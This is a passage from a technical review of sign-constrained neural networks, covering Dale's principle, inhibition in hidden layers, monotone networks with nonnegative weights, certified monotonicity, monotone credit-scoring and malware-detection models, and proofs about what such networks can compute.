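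This suggests that accurate networks may have a high Dale index simply because their last hidden units are more specific to particular classes. Suppose a unit strongly supports 50 of 1,000 classes, with a weight of 1 to each. If its weights add up to zero, it could have a weight of about −0.05 to each of the other 950. Its index would then be 0.95, and a count of signs would label it inhibitory, although its main job is to recognise those 50 classes.

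Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that sign consistency and accuracy are positively correlated in networks trained in the usual way, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. The design of the network may affect both. Papernotes reports a higher index in one family of networks when they use batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. We also can't infer from the correlation what would happen if a designer forced every index to 1. Several of the earlier Dale networks in the EISep experiments had perfectly consistent signs but learned poorly.

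Consistent signs can also appear without a softmax. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes a network that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. The network computes 16 shared features and gives each neuron its own weights on them. For 11 of the features, more than 90% of the nonzero weights have the same sign. Unlike softmax probabilities, the predicted responses don't have to add up to 1, so adding a constant to every weight would change the predictions.

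Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also found that channels with different outgoing signs respond to different features in the middle layers of image classifiers, where the softmax argument does not apply. Channels with mostly positive outgoing weights tended to respond to localized, object-like features, while those with mostly negative outgoing weights tended to respond to features spread across the background.

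### What inhibition does in hidden layers

We can know that a connection is inhibitory without knowing what it is for. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that explanations of image networks usually describe only how a unit combines simpler parts, as when a rabbit detector combines ears, eyes and legs. They leave out how the unit stays inactive for other things that share some of those parts. In their theory, each feature has an "inhibitory surround", a set of other features that suppress it and so make it selective. They tested the theory by deleting inhibitory connections.

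To find out what suppresses a unit, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, look for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit it at once. On these images, the negative weights prevent a false response. Their example is a banana detector that must not respond to a duck's bill, and the worked example with contributions of 50 and −49 is another such case. They don't look for the images that make the unit's input most negative, because ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, so the extreme values make no difference to the unit's output. In the image network InceptionV1, one curve-detecting unit is excited by a curve in one orientation and inhibited by a differently oriented curve elsewhere in the same image.

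They also tested how well 48 participants understood inhibition. Each trial showed six image patches that strongly activated a feature of InceptionV1. From nine new patches, participants then chose the one they thought would activate the feature most and the one they thought would inhibit it most. They recognised the activating patch well in early, middle and late layers, but were significantly better at finding the inhibiting patch in the first layer than in later ones. Unlike a feature for a complex object, an early feature often has an obvious opposite. For example, the opposite of a feature that responds to orange above black is black above orange.

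A Dale network could help with this problem because its inhibition comes from separate units. A person could study each inhibitory unit by looking at the images that excite it, which is the part of the test that people did well. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Superposition would still get in the way, because negative weights can also serve to remove interference between features that share units. Hamblin and colleagues show the difference with small networks whose outputs each report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One way to compute this is

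h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

With one input on, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. With both on, it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the computation requires the inhibition from h₂. When the researchers trained a network to do this for six pairs of inputs, each pair affected only its own output if the network had enough hidden units. With fewer, a pair also excited and inhibited the outputs for unrelated pairs, and the two effects largely cancelled.

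Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. In its deeper layers, the same images often produced the most excitation and inhibition across many different units. Some images, including a dog's face, a bird and an emergency vehicle, were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features sampled. It is unlikely that all these features need inhibition to distinguish them from an emergency vehicle, so much of it probably cancels interference. An auditor could not tell from an inhibitory label whether a unit helps distinguish features or cancels interference.

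## What can an auditor prove about a network with nonnegative weights?

A network with nonnegative weights has no inhibitory connections that an auditor could misread. It is also monotone, so an auditor can prove facts about its outputs without knowing what any unit represents.

### Why the output can't fall

The proof starts with a single unit, which outputs

σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where the a's are the activations that reach it, the w's are their weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. Suppose that some of the activations rise and none fall. No weight is negative, so no term of the sum falls, and neither does the sum. If σ never decreases, the unit's output doesn't fall either. The same argument then applies to the next layer and every layer after it, up to the network's output.

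The bias can have any sign because it doesn't change with the inputs. The activations can be negative too. But the argument fails if σ ever decreases, as GELU does. GELU's output falls from almost 0 to about −0.17 as its input rises from far below zero to about −0.75, so positive weights do not guarantee that a GELU network is monotone.

### Two evaluations instead of a search

Auditors often need to know how high or low an output can go when each input may vary within some range. In a monotone network, the output is lowest when every input is at its lowest and highest when every input is at its highest. Evaluating the network at those two points gives the output's exact range, even with a thousand inputs.

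Here is the worked example with its negative weights made positive and a bias of −9 added to one unit:

h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(5x₁ + 2x₂ − 9, 0)

y = 5h₁ + 7h₂

Let x₁ vary from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 4. At (1, 0), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and y is 10. At (3, 4), h₁ is 10, h₂ is 14 and y is 148. So y always lies between 10 and 148.

In the original network, which has weights of −2 and −7, the same two corners give −25 and 1, but the true range is −75 to 36. The maximum is at (1.6, 4), the point on the edge of the box where h₂ switches on, so even checking all four corners would miss it. A quicker method is to bound each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 2 and 10 and h₂ between 0 and 15, so y must lie between 10 − 105 = −95 and 50 − 0 = 50. This range contains the true one but is too wide, because h₁ and h₂ can't take the values needed for either bound at the same time. With nonnegative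 weights, all units reach their lowest values at one corner and their highest at the other, so bounding each unit separately gives the exact range.

Finding the exact range of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard, as we can show by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A condition such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes

1 − max(1 − s, 0), where s = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)

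which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. To rule out values between true and false, the network also subtracts x − max(2x − 1, 0) for every input x. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A puzzle with 50 conditions then has a solution exactly when the network's largest output is 50. A fast method for finding that output would solve every such puzzle, although the network has only one hidden layer.

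### Explaining a single decision

The two corners also help to explain individual decisions. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that guarantees the classifier's answer as long as they keep their values, whatever happens to the others. It is minimal if no feature can be left out. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, give an algorithm that finds one:

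1. Make two copies of the input, a low copy and a high copy.
2. Choose a feature. Set it to its lowest possible value in the low copy and its highest in the high copy.
3. Run the classifier on both copies. If the answers match, leave the feature free. If they differ, restore its original value in both copies and add it to the explanation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

One example is a classifier that grades students. The score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. A score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5 and earns an A.

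| Feature tested | Score of low copy | Score of high copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5 (C) | 9.5 (A) | Keep |
| Exam | 3.5 (E) | 9.5 (A) | Keep |
| Homework | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | Leave free |
| Project | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | Leave free |

The explanation is that the student scored 10 on both the quiz and the exam. It is minimal because a feature that changed the answer when freed would still change it after more features were freed. Testing the features in another order can produce a different explanation. A similar algorithm finds a minimal set of features that could change the answer, such as the exam alone.

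Each explanation takes two evaluations per feature. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, which searches for explanations by sampling and can't guarantee that they hold. On a bankruptcy dataset, Anchor ran the classifier 1,217 times on average, compared with 24 for their method. 64% of Anchor's explanations failed for at least one possible input. The classifiers in this comparison were built from decision trees, but the method uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works equally well for a monotone network.

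Finding every explanation is much harder. Determining whether a decision has more explanations than half the number of features is NP-complete. An auditor can therefore get one correct explanation quickly without knowing how many others there are. The explanation also leaves out the hidden units, so it doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

### Monotone networks with negative weights

Some networks are monotone even though they have negative weights. For example,

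y = 3 × max(x, 0) − 2 × max(x − 1, 0)

rises with a slope of 3 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 1 after that. To prove that such a network is monotone, one has to check its slope for every combination of active units.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use an optimization program to verify that a network is monotone. They first train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty for negative slopes at randomly chosen inputs. A solver then finds the smallest slope anywhere in the allowed box of inputs. If that slope is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. Checking a network with 100 units in its hidden layer took less than four seconds, but an exact answer becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. The solver can stop early, and the lower bound it has reached by then is sometimes enough to prove the network monotone. For deeper networks,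 they check two layers at a time. A monotone network can fail this check, because some of its pairs of layers may not be monotone, so they train each pair to be monotone.

The researchers also show why testing is not enough. One of their networks predicted whether people with criminal records would reoffend. When they varied one person's four conviction counts one at a time, the predicted risk rose with each count. But the solver found a combination of lower counts that gave a higher risk.

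In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from input to output had weights that multiplied to a negative number. An auditor who has the certificate can still use the two-corner method and the explanation algorithm on this network, as if its weights were nonnegative. However, its weights are no easier to read than those of an ordinary network.

### A monotone top on an unconstrained bottom

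Many inputs, such as pixels, have no natural direction, so requiring the whole network to be monotone makes little sense. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) constrains only the later layers, so the outputs are monotone in the features that the unconstrained early layers compute. In one example, the network misclassified a handwritten 5 as a 3. The researchers found a hidden feature that could only raise the score for 3, then an image filter that could only raise that feature, and finally the part of the image where the filter responded.

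This kind of tracing is less reliable in an ordinary network, where the direction of a feature's effect can depend on the values of the other features. The researchers warn against trying to correct the mistake by editing that part of the image, because the filters are not monotone in the pixels and the result would be unpredictable.

In its larger study, *MonoNet* (Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) classifies immune cells into 20 types from measurements of 13 proteins. The network compresses the measurements into eight features, then passes these through layers with positive weights. It reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for a small decision tree and 99.6% for a tree the researchers considered too deep to interpret.

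MonoNet multiplies each feature and each output by its own factor, which can be negative, so that a feature can raise some scores and lower others. A feature raises an output's score if their two factors have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. It follows, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that any two outputs respond to all eight features either in the same directions or in opposite ones. At least ten of the 20 cell types must therefore have the same direction for every feature, so the directions alone can't explain why the network predicted one of those ten rather than another.

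The meaning of the features is also uncertain. To interpret them, the researchers compared the cells that activated a feature most and least, calculated attributions, and ran a method for inferring causes. For the fourth feature, the first two methods picked out the same four proteins, but the third picked out only two of those and one other. The network guarantees the direction of the feature's effect on each score, but any claim about what the feature represents depends on these approximate methods.

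Almost every neural network classifier is already monotone in its last layer. That layer is usually a weighted sum, so increasing a feature always moves a given score in the same direction. MonoNet extends this property over several layers, but the unconstrained layers before them can still produce polysemantic features.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the constraint changes the features a network learns. They trained networks to distinguish two digits using two final features, one that could only favour the first digit and one that could only favour the second. They then erased the 5% of pixels that most affected the first feature. This made a 2 look like a 7 in the constrained network, but barely changed what the image appeared to show in the unconstrained one. The result suggests that the constraint can lead the unconstrained layers to learn more sensible features, although the evidence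 is a few examples from three pairs of digits, judged by eye.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a legal reason to want readable models. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of an automated credit assessment. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A monotone model makes such explanations easier to give, though neither rule requires one.

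The credit bureau Equifax sells a constrained neural network called NeuroDecision and announced a US patent for it (Equifax, 2018). According to *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020), NeuroDecision enforces monotonicity by eliminating negative paths, so a feature that should raise the score can never lower it.

Miller compares this with a traditional scorecard, where an applicant gets 0, 40, 60 or 75 points for a feature depending on its value. An applicant with 40 points has lost 35 from the maximum, and the lender can report the features with the largest losses as the reasons for refusal. In a neural network, the points for one feature depend on the values of the other features. But if the network is monotone, the best value is always at the same end of the range, and moving towards it never lowers the score. Without the constraint, an applicant who followed the lender's advice might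 end up with a lower score.

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) found that NeuroDecision's reasons were logical and actionable "without exception", while unconstrained models gave illogical reasons that would mislead consumers. But the constraint partly guarantees this result, because it ensures that the reasons point in the expected direction. An illogical reason may also accurately describe an illogical model, in which case the model is at fault.

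Monotonicity fixes the direction of an input's effect but not its size, which can still depend on the rest of the credit application. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), a presentation on a project in Spain's regulatory sandbox, therefore goes too far in describing monotone models as "fully explainable and interpretable". An auditor should also check that the finished network is monotone, because some training methods can't guarantee it by themselves. In an Equifax patent application, for example, Turner, Jordan and Joshua describe training with a term that only approximates the monotonic constraint.

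### Malware that can't hide behind harmless code

Attackers often disguise malicious programs by adding harmless content. A detector that treats some content as evidence of safety can be fooled this way. If the detector is monotone and adding harmless content can only raise its inputs, this tactic never helps the attacker.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and on three simpler classifiers that give each byte sequence or word a single weight. The attackers knew everything about all four models but could only add content.

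| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, nonnegative (%) | Evaded, ordinary (%) | Evaded, nonnegative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |

Seven added words were enough to fool the ordinary spam filters on every message in the 2006 collection, and four were enough in the 2007 collection. The nonnegative filters gave those words a weight of zero. They were less accurate when nobody was attacking, because they could not use signs that a message was legitimate.

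In theory, no file should have evaded the nonnegative MalConv. Fleshman and colleagues traced the exceptions to padding. MalConv fills the unused space after each file with a special value, and the trained network counted this value as slight evidence of malware, probably because the malicious files in its training data were shorter. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. *Mal2GCN* (2021) notes that attacks in later studies also evaded the nonnegative MalConv by appending content.

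Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a monotone detector is safe from a given set of changes if those changes can never lower any of its features. That condition often fails. A common set of features for Windows programs includes each character's share of the text, and adding text can lower that share. On these features, a monotone network resisted attack for only 71.5% of the malicious files, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained one. When the researchers switched to 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower, no attack succeeded against either network. But the proof covers only the monotone network, which was much worse at telling malicious files from harmless ones.

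Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features based on how easily an attacker could change them. An attacker can easily remove Microsoft's digital signature from a program but would struggle to add one to malware, so the researchers used a feature that is 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. Their detector, a set of decision trees, caught 61.9% of malware with about 1% false alarms, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained detector. The unconstrained detector also had about twice as many features, which may explain part of the difference.

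They recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either of two detectors flagged it. Together, the detectors caught 73% of malware. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and the attacks they considered cannot make it miss those files.

The more recent *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) puts a monotone stage after an unconstrained network and still proves that adding items to an Android app can't help it evade detection. The unconstrained network turns each item found in the app, such as a requested permission, into a list of numbers. The detector keeps only the largest value in each position and adds these up with nonnegative weights. If three items have values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in some position, the detector keeps 0.9, and a fourth item can only leave that value unchanged or raise it. None of the five attacks tested evaded the detector, and under attack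 it kept the best balance between missed malware and false alarms of all the detectors compared. The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise items, and it does not establish what the numbers mean.

### When more has no meaning

All of these uses depend on inputs with a meaningful order. A lender cares how large a debt is, but a brighter pixel does not make an image more likely to show a cat. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing logical explanations, and ordinary image classifiers do not satisfy it.

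Someone also has to know whether each input should raise or lower the output. If a designer wrongly assumes that risk rises with some input, the auditor can prove that the network is monotone without discovering the mistake. Some inputs don't affect the output in a single direction. Both high and low body temperatures can indicate illness, for instance, so a designer would need to know the normal temperature and use an on/off pair, with one input for degrees above normal and another for degrees below.

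With more than two classes, monotone scores don't guarantee monotone probabilities. Softmax compares the scores, so an attacker can get a cat classified as a potato by raising the "potato" score without lowering the "cat" score. Fleshman and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which made confident mistakes harder to produce. Stronger attacks still defeated their image classifiers, because an attacker can make pixels darker as well as brighter.

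## Which functions can sign-constrained networks compute?

A nonnegative-weight network is monotone, so no matter how many units it has, it can't compute a function whose output sometimes falls when an input rises. One example is exclusive-or, which takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Supplying each input with its opposite

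The network can compute exclusive-or if it also receives 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ as inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1) + ReLU(x₂ + (1 − x₁) − 1)

Every weight is 1, and each hidden unit has a bias of −1. One unit outputs 1 for (1, 0), the other outputs 1 for (0, 1), and each outputs 0 for every other input. The same method works for any function of n bits, using one unit for each row of the truth table where the function outputs 1. That unit adds up the n inputs that are 1 in its row and has a bias of −(n − 1). Each unit is easy to read, but some functions need a great many of them, such as 524,288 units to decide whether an odd number of 20 bits are 1.

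The network is still monotone in each of its four inputs. But raising x₁ also lowers 1 − x₁, so an auditor can't infer from this how x₁ affects the output. When x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two-corner method also becomes less precise. The output is 0 with all four inputs at 0 and 2 with all four at 1. The upper value exceeds the true maximum of 1 because x₁ and 1 − x₁ can't both be 1.

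If every input x comes with its opposite, 1 − x, monotonicity doesn't rule out any function. Raising x lowers 1 − x, so no list of inputs can be at least as large as a different list in every entry. A designer can keep part of the guarantee by supplying opposites only where they are needed. For example, a lender could supply 1 − x for the length of a loan but not for the number of missed payments, and the risk score would stay monotone in missed payments.

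### What nonnegative weights and ReLU leave out

A network with nonnegative weights and ReLU activations also can't compute many monotone functions. A function of one input is convex if its slope never falls as the input rises. With several inputs, the same must hold along every straight line. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function. The whole network therefore computes a convex function, so it can't represent diminishing returns.

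*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives √x as an example. Suppose a network's output stays within c of √x everywhere between 0 and 1. The output is then at most c at x = 0 and at most 1 + c at x = 1. Because the network is convex, its output at x = 1/4 can't lie above the line joining those two bounds, which has height 1/4 + c there. But the output must also be at least 1/2 − c, since √(1/4) = 1/2. Both conditions can hold only if c is at least 1/8, so adding units or layers can't reduce the maximum error below 1/8.

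ReLU networks with nonnegative weights can't compute every function that is both monotone and convex. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that these networks can't compute max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers. Raising an input can switch units on but never off, so the output's slope with respect to each input can only rise. But if x₁ is 0.6, the slope of max(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₁ is 1 while x₂ is below 0.6 and drops to 0 once x₂ passes it. Even when these networks only approximate max(x₁, x₂), their average error stays above some fixed amount, whatever their size.

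For two bits, max(x₁, x₂) is "or". The network can't output this exactly, because if switching on either bit alone raises the output from 0 to 1, switching on both must raise it to at least 2. In practice a cut-off often solves this, since x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 computes "or". But a cut-off doesn't always help. If a college admits students who score at least 1 in both of two subjects, it should accept (1, 1) and reject (2, 0) and (0, 2). This rule is monotone, but a convex score for (1, 1) can't exceed the average of the scores for the other two, so if they fall below the cut-off, so does (1, 1).

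Supplying 1 − x as an input alongside x removes some of these limits, because two nonnegative weights on x and 1 − x act like a single weight of either sign, plus a constant. The first layer is then effectively unconstrained. Bakaev and colleagues call a network with a free first layer and nonnegative weights afterwards an input convex neural network, and note that it can compute every convex function made of finitely many flat pieces. One such function is the larger of two nonnegative numbers, which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1). The network still cannot compute √x.

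### Activations that level off on either side

The remaining limit comes from ReLU. ReLU levels off on the left, where its output stays at 0. Its mirror image, min(x, 0), levels off on the right. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that a network with nonnegative weights and three hidden layers can fit any finite set of monotone data if its activation functions level off on alternating sides. It can therefore approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as we like. For "or", a single unit of the mirrored kind is enough:

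y = 1 + min(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

Combining the two kinds of unit gives a step:

max(min(αx − 0.5, 0) + 1, 0)

This function is 0 when αx is below −0.5 and 1 when it is above 0.5, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. Steps like this let a network test whether an input exceeds some value, and the proof builds everything else from such tests.

Sartor and colleagues also show that ReLU networks whose weights are all zero or negative can approximate every monotone function, although those with nonnegative weights can't. The network needs at least four layers, and the number of layers must be even so that the minus signs cancel along every path from input to output. A weight of −1, a ReLU and another weight of −1 turn x into −max(−x, 0), which is min(x, 0). This is the mirrored activation function, so it doesn't have to be added separately, and the network can compute "or" as 1 − max(1 − x₁ − x₂,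 0).

These designs make the signs harder to interpret. In a network with only negative weights, every unit inhibits the next layer, but an input can still only raise the output, because it inhibits units that would otherwise inhibit others. Mirrored units have negative activations, so a positive weight on one lowers the next sum. In the version that Sartor and colleagues recommend for training, the stored weights can have either sign, and each weight's sign determines which of the two activation functions applies to it, so a negative weight there does not mean inhibition. The auditor can still rely on monotonicity, but can no longer read a positive weight as evidence "for" and a negative one as evidence "against".

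### How many units monotonicity can cost

Mikulincer and Reichman proved an earlier version of the four-layer result for threshold units, which output 1 if their sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Their construction starts from n examples with d inputs each, sorted by the value the network should output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit checks whether one input is at least as large as in one of the examples.
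2. In the second, each unit switches on if the input passes all d checks for one example.
3. In the third, unit i switches on if any second-layer unit numbered i or higher is on.
4. The output adds the difference between the values for examples i and i − 1 for every third-layer unit i that is on.

The output is the highest value among the examples that the input equals or exceeds in every respect. A person could understand this rule, but the network is a lookup table. Approximating a function requires a fine grid of examples. If the function has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, the formula for the number of units gives about 12 quadrillion for an error of at most 0.1.

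Mikulincer and Reichman show that threshold networks with non-negative weights can need more units than those with free weights. Suppose each example is at least as large as the one before it in every input, and each needs a different output. Going from one example to the next can only switch first-layer units on, and at least one must switch on for the output to change. The first layer therefore needs about one unit per example. Threshold networks with free weights can fit n well-separated examples with a number of units that grows only like √n.

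For some functions, the gap in size between networks with and without negative weights is exponential. The proof relies on results about circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates instead of weighted sums. A circuit without NOT gates is monotone, just like a network without negative weights. One monotone function takes a bit for each pair of people in a group, indicating whether they know each other, and computes whether everyone can be paired off with someone they know. It is monotone because adding an acquaintance never spoils a pairing that already works. Circuits with NOT gates can compute this function with a number of gates polynomial in the number of inputs, but Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that circuits without them need more than any polynomial number. In 1988, Éva Tardos found a monotone function for which the gap between the two kinds of circuit is exponential.

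Mikulincer and Reichman extend Tardos's result to neural networks. A threshold unit with nonnegative weights can be replaced by a polynomial-size circuit of AND and OR gates. A small monotone network for Tardos's function would therefore give a small circuit without NOT gates, which Tardos ruled out. For inputs between 0 and 1, they treat each input as the probability that a bit is 1 and use the function's average value as the target. A network with unconstrained weights can approximate this average with polynomially many units, while a threshold network with nonnegative weights needs exponentially many to get within 1/2.

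Sign constraints can also increase the number of layers a network needs. Bakaev and colleagues study the function ReLU(x₃ + ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁))) and its extension to n inputs. A ReLU network with nonnegative weights needs n hidden layers to compute the n-input version exactly. With unconstrained weights, two are enough, because two hidden layers can represent every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, as Brunck and colleagues proved in 2026.

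These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that a credit score or a malware detector resembles Tardos's function. But they are a reason to consider the networks that Liu and colleagues certify, which are monotone despite having negative weights. Such a network may need far fewer units than a sign-constrained one, but an auditor has to run a solver to check that it is monotone.

### Sign constraints after a free first layer

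Besides making a network monotonic, sign constraints can make it split its data into simple groups. *Sign Constrained Rectifier Networks with Applications to Pattern Decompositions* (An, Ke and colleagues, 2015) does this by leaving the first layer's weights free and fixing the signs of the weights in later layers. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017) extends this from two classes to several.

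With one hidden layer and output weights that are zero or negative, the region that the network accepts is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The network can separate a finite set of positive examples from a finite set of negative ones exactly when no negative example lies in the smallest convex region around the positive ones. Exclusive-or passes this test, because the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) misses both (0, 0) and (1, 1). One suitable network is

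y = 1 − 2 max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) − 2 max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0)

which is 1 for the positive examples and −1 for the negative ones.

A linear rule explains each rejection by such a network. The rule is formed from the units that are active for the rejected input, without their ReLUs. Because the output weights can't be positive, removing the other units and the ReLUs can't lower any input's score, so the rule still accepts every positive example. For the input (1, 1), only the unit computing x₁ + x₂ − 1 is active, so the rule rejects an input if 1 − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is negative. The network rejects (1, 1) because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, which is true of no positive example.

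A network with two hidden layers, and no positive weights after the first, can separate any two finite sets that don't overlap. The proof divides the negative examples into clusters so that the smallest convex region around each cluster contains no positive examples. Each cluster then gets a second-layer unit that responds to all of its members and to none of the positive examples. Dividing the problem this way could help an auditor, but the number of pieces can be large. A layer of 20 units has more than a million possible sets of active units, each with its own rule, and in the worst case every negative example needs its own cluster. An and colleagues recommend using few hidden units for this reason. Their proofs also don't establish what the first layer's units mean.

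### A single unit whose inputs have fixed signs

Each unit in a Dale network receives inputs whose signs are fixed. The simplest such unit is a perceptron, which outputs one value if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and another if it doesn't.

Legenstein and Maass (2008), in *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons*, describe two results from 1989. Amit, Wong and Campbell proved that a version of the perceptron's usual learning rule finds weights with the required signs whenever such weights exist. Amit, Campbell and Wong calculated how many random patterns with random labels a perceptron can learn. The limit is about two patterns per input with free signs and exactly half that with fixed signs, so a unit with 1,000 inputs can learn about 1,000 labels instead of 2,000. This is a small loss, considering that fixing the signs leaves only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰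 possible sign patterns. *High performance associative memory models and sign constraints* reports that sign constraints leave about half the theoretical capacity in networks that store patterns and recover them from corrupted copies, and that the constrained networks tolerate less corruption.

How much fixing the signs of a perceptron's weights limits it depends heavily on the patterns it has to label. Legenstein and Maass prove that the largest set a perceptron can label in every possible way has n patterns if the signs are fixed, compared with n + 1 if they are free, where n is the number of inputs. With free signs, a perceptron can label any n linearly independent patterns in every possible way, but with fixed signs it sometimes can't. For example, a unit with nonnegative weights that accepts (1, 0, 0) must also accept (1, 1, 0), and one that accepts (1, 1, 0) must also accept (1, 1,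 1), so only four of the eight labellings of these patterns are possible. With 100 patterns arranged like this, only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings are possible.

For n linearly independent patterns, every labelling is possible if and only if the weights v that give every pattern a weighted sum of 1 are all nonzero and have the required signs. For the three patterns above, v is (1, 0, 0), so they fail this test. With nonnegative weights, patterns whose entries are nonnegative and have the same total always pass, because the weights in v are then equal and positive. If the totals are the same, one pattern can't be larger than another in some entries without being smaller in others. Supplying 1 − x with every input x makes the totals equal, since each pair adds up to 1. In simulations, Legenstein and Maass found that small differences between the totals quickly reduced the share of pattern sets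 that passed, and that sparse patterns were easier to label than dense ones.

We can restore the lost capacity by giving the unit each input twice, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one. The 1,000 inputs become 2,000, and the unit can again learn roughly 2,000 labels.

### Turning any network into a Dale network

The same doubling turns any ReLU network into a Dale network. Take a hidden unit with activation h and outgoing weights of both signs. Replace it with two units that have the same incoming weights and bias as the original, so that both always output h. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. A unit in the next layer that used to receive wh now receives

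max(w, 0)h + min(w, 0)h = wh

so nothing after this point changes. Repeat this for every hidden unit that has outgoing weights of both signs. Copying a unit also copies the connections into it, which gives the units before it some additional outgoing weights. But these have the same signs as the originals, so a unit that already obeys Dale's principle continues to do so. Inputs can be duplicated in the same way, provided they are never negative.

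The resulting network computes exactly the same function. Its width at most doubles, and its number of connections also at most doubles because each original outgoing weight belongs to only one of a unit's two copies. Units that feed only into a softmax don't need copies, since adding a constant to all of a unit's outgoing weights can give them the same sign without changing the probabilities.

Suppose that a unit responds to both cats and cars and connects to three units in the next layer:

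| | Weight to A | Weight to B | Weight to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Excitatory copy | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Inhibitory copy | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Both copies respond to cats and cars, as the original did, so one polysemantic unit has become two. Any test based on what activates a unit, such as class consistency or word intrusion, gives each copy the original's score. The labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" add no information, because anyone could already read the signs of the original weights. Satisfying Dale's principle is therefore not enough to make a network interpretable. A developer required to use a Dale network could train an ordinary one and convert it afterwards.

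Other researchers have used similar conversions for biological models. *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource* (2019) describes the Parisien transform, which keeps the original units excitatory and sends their negative influence through a separate group of inhibitory units. In *Dale's Principle is necessary for an optimal neuronal network's dynamics*, Catsigeras (2013) duplicates neurons to argue that the networks with the richest behaviour must obey Dale's principle. Catsigeras shows that, among networks with the same types of connection between groups of neurons, the richest has the most neurons. If one of its neurons had both excitatory and inhibitory connections, splitting that neuron would produce a larger network of the same kind, which is a contradiction. The extra richness comes from having more neurons that can be in different states, so the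 theorem is not evidence that Dale networks are easier to understand.

### Why training might give a different result

The conversion proves that a Dale network can be as hard to read as any other. A network trained under the constraint from the start might still be easier to read, because training need not produce pairs of identical units. Even if the network started with such a pair, the two copies would probably diverge, because each receives its training signal only through its own outgoing weights. The excitatory copy adapts to the units it excites, and the inhibitory copy adapts to the units it suppresses.

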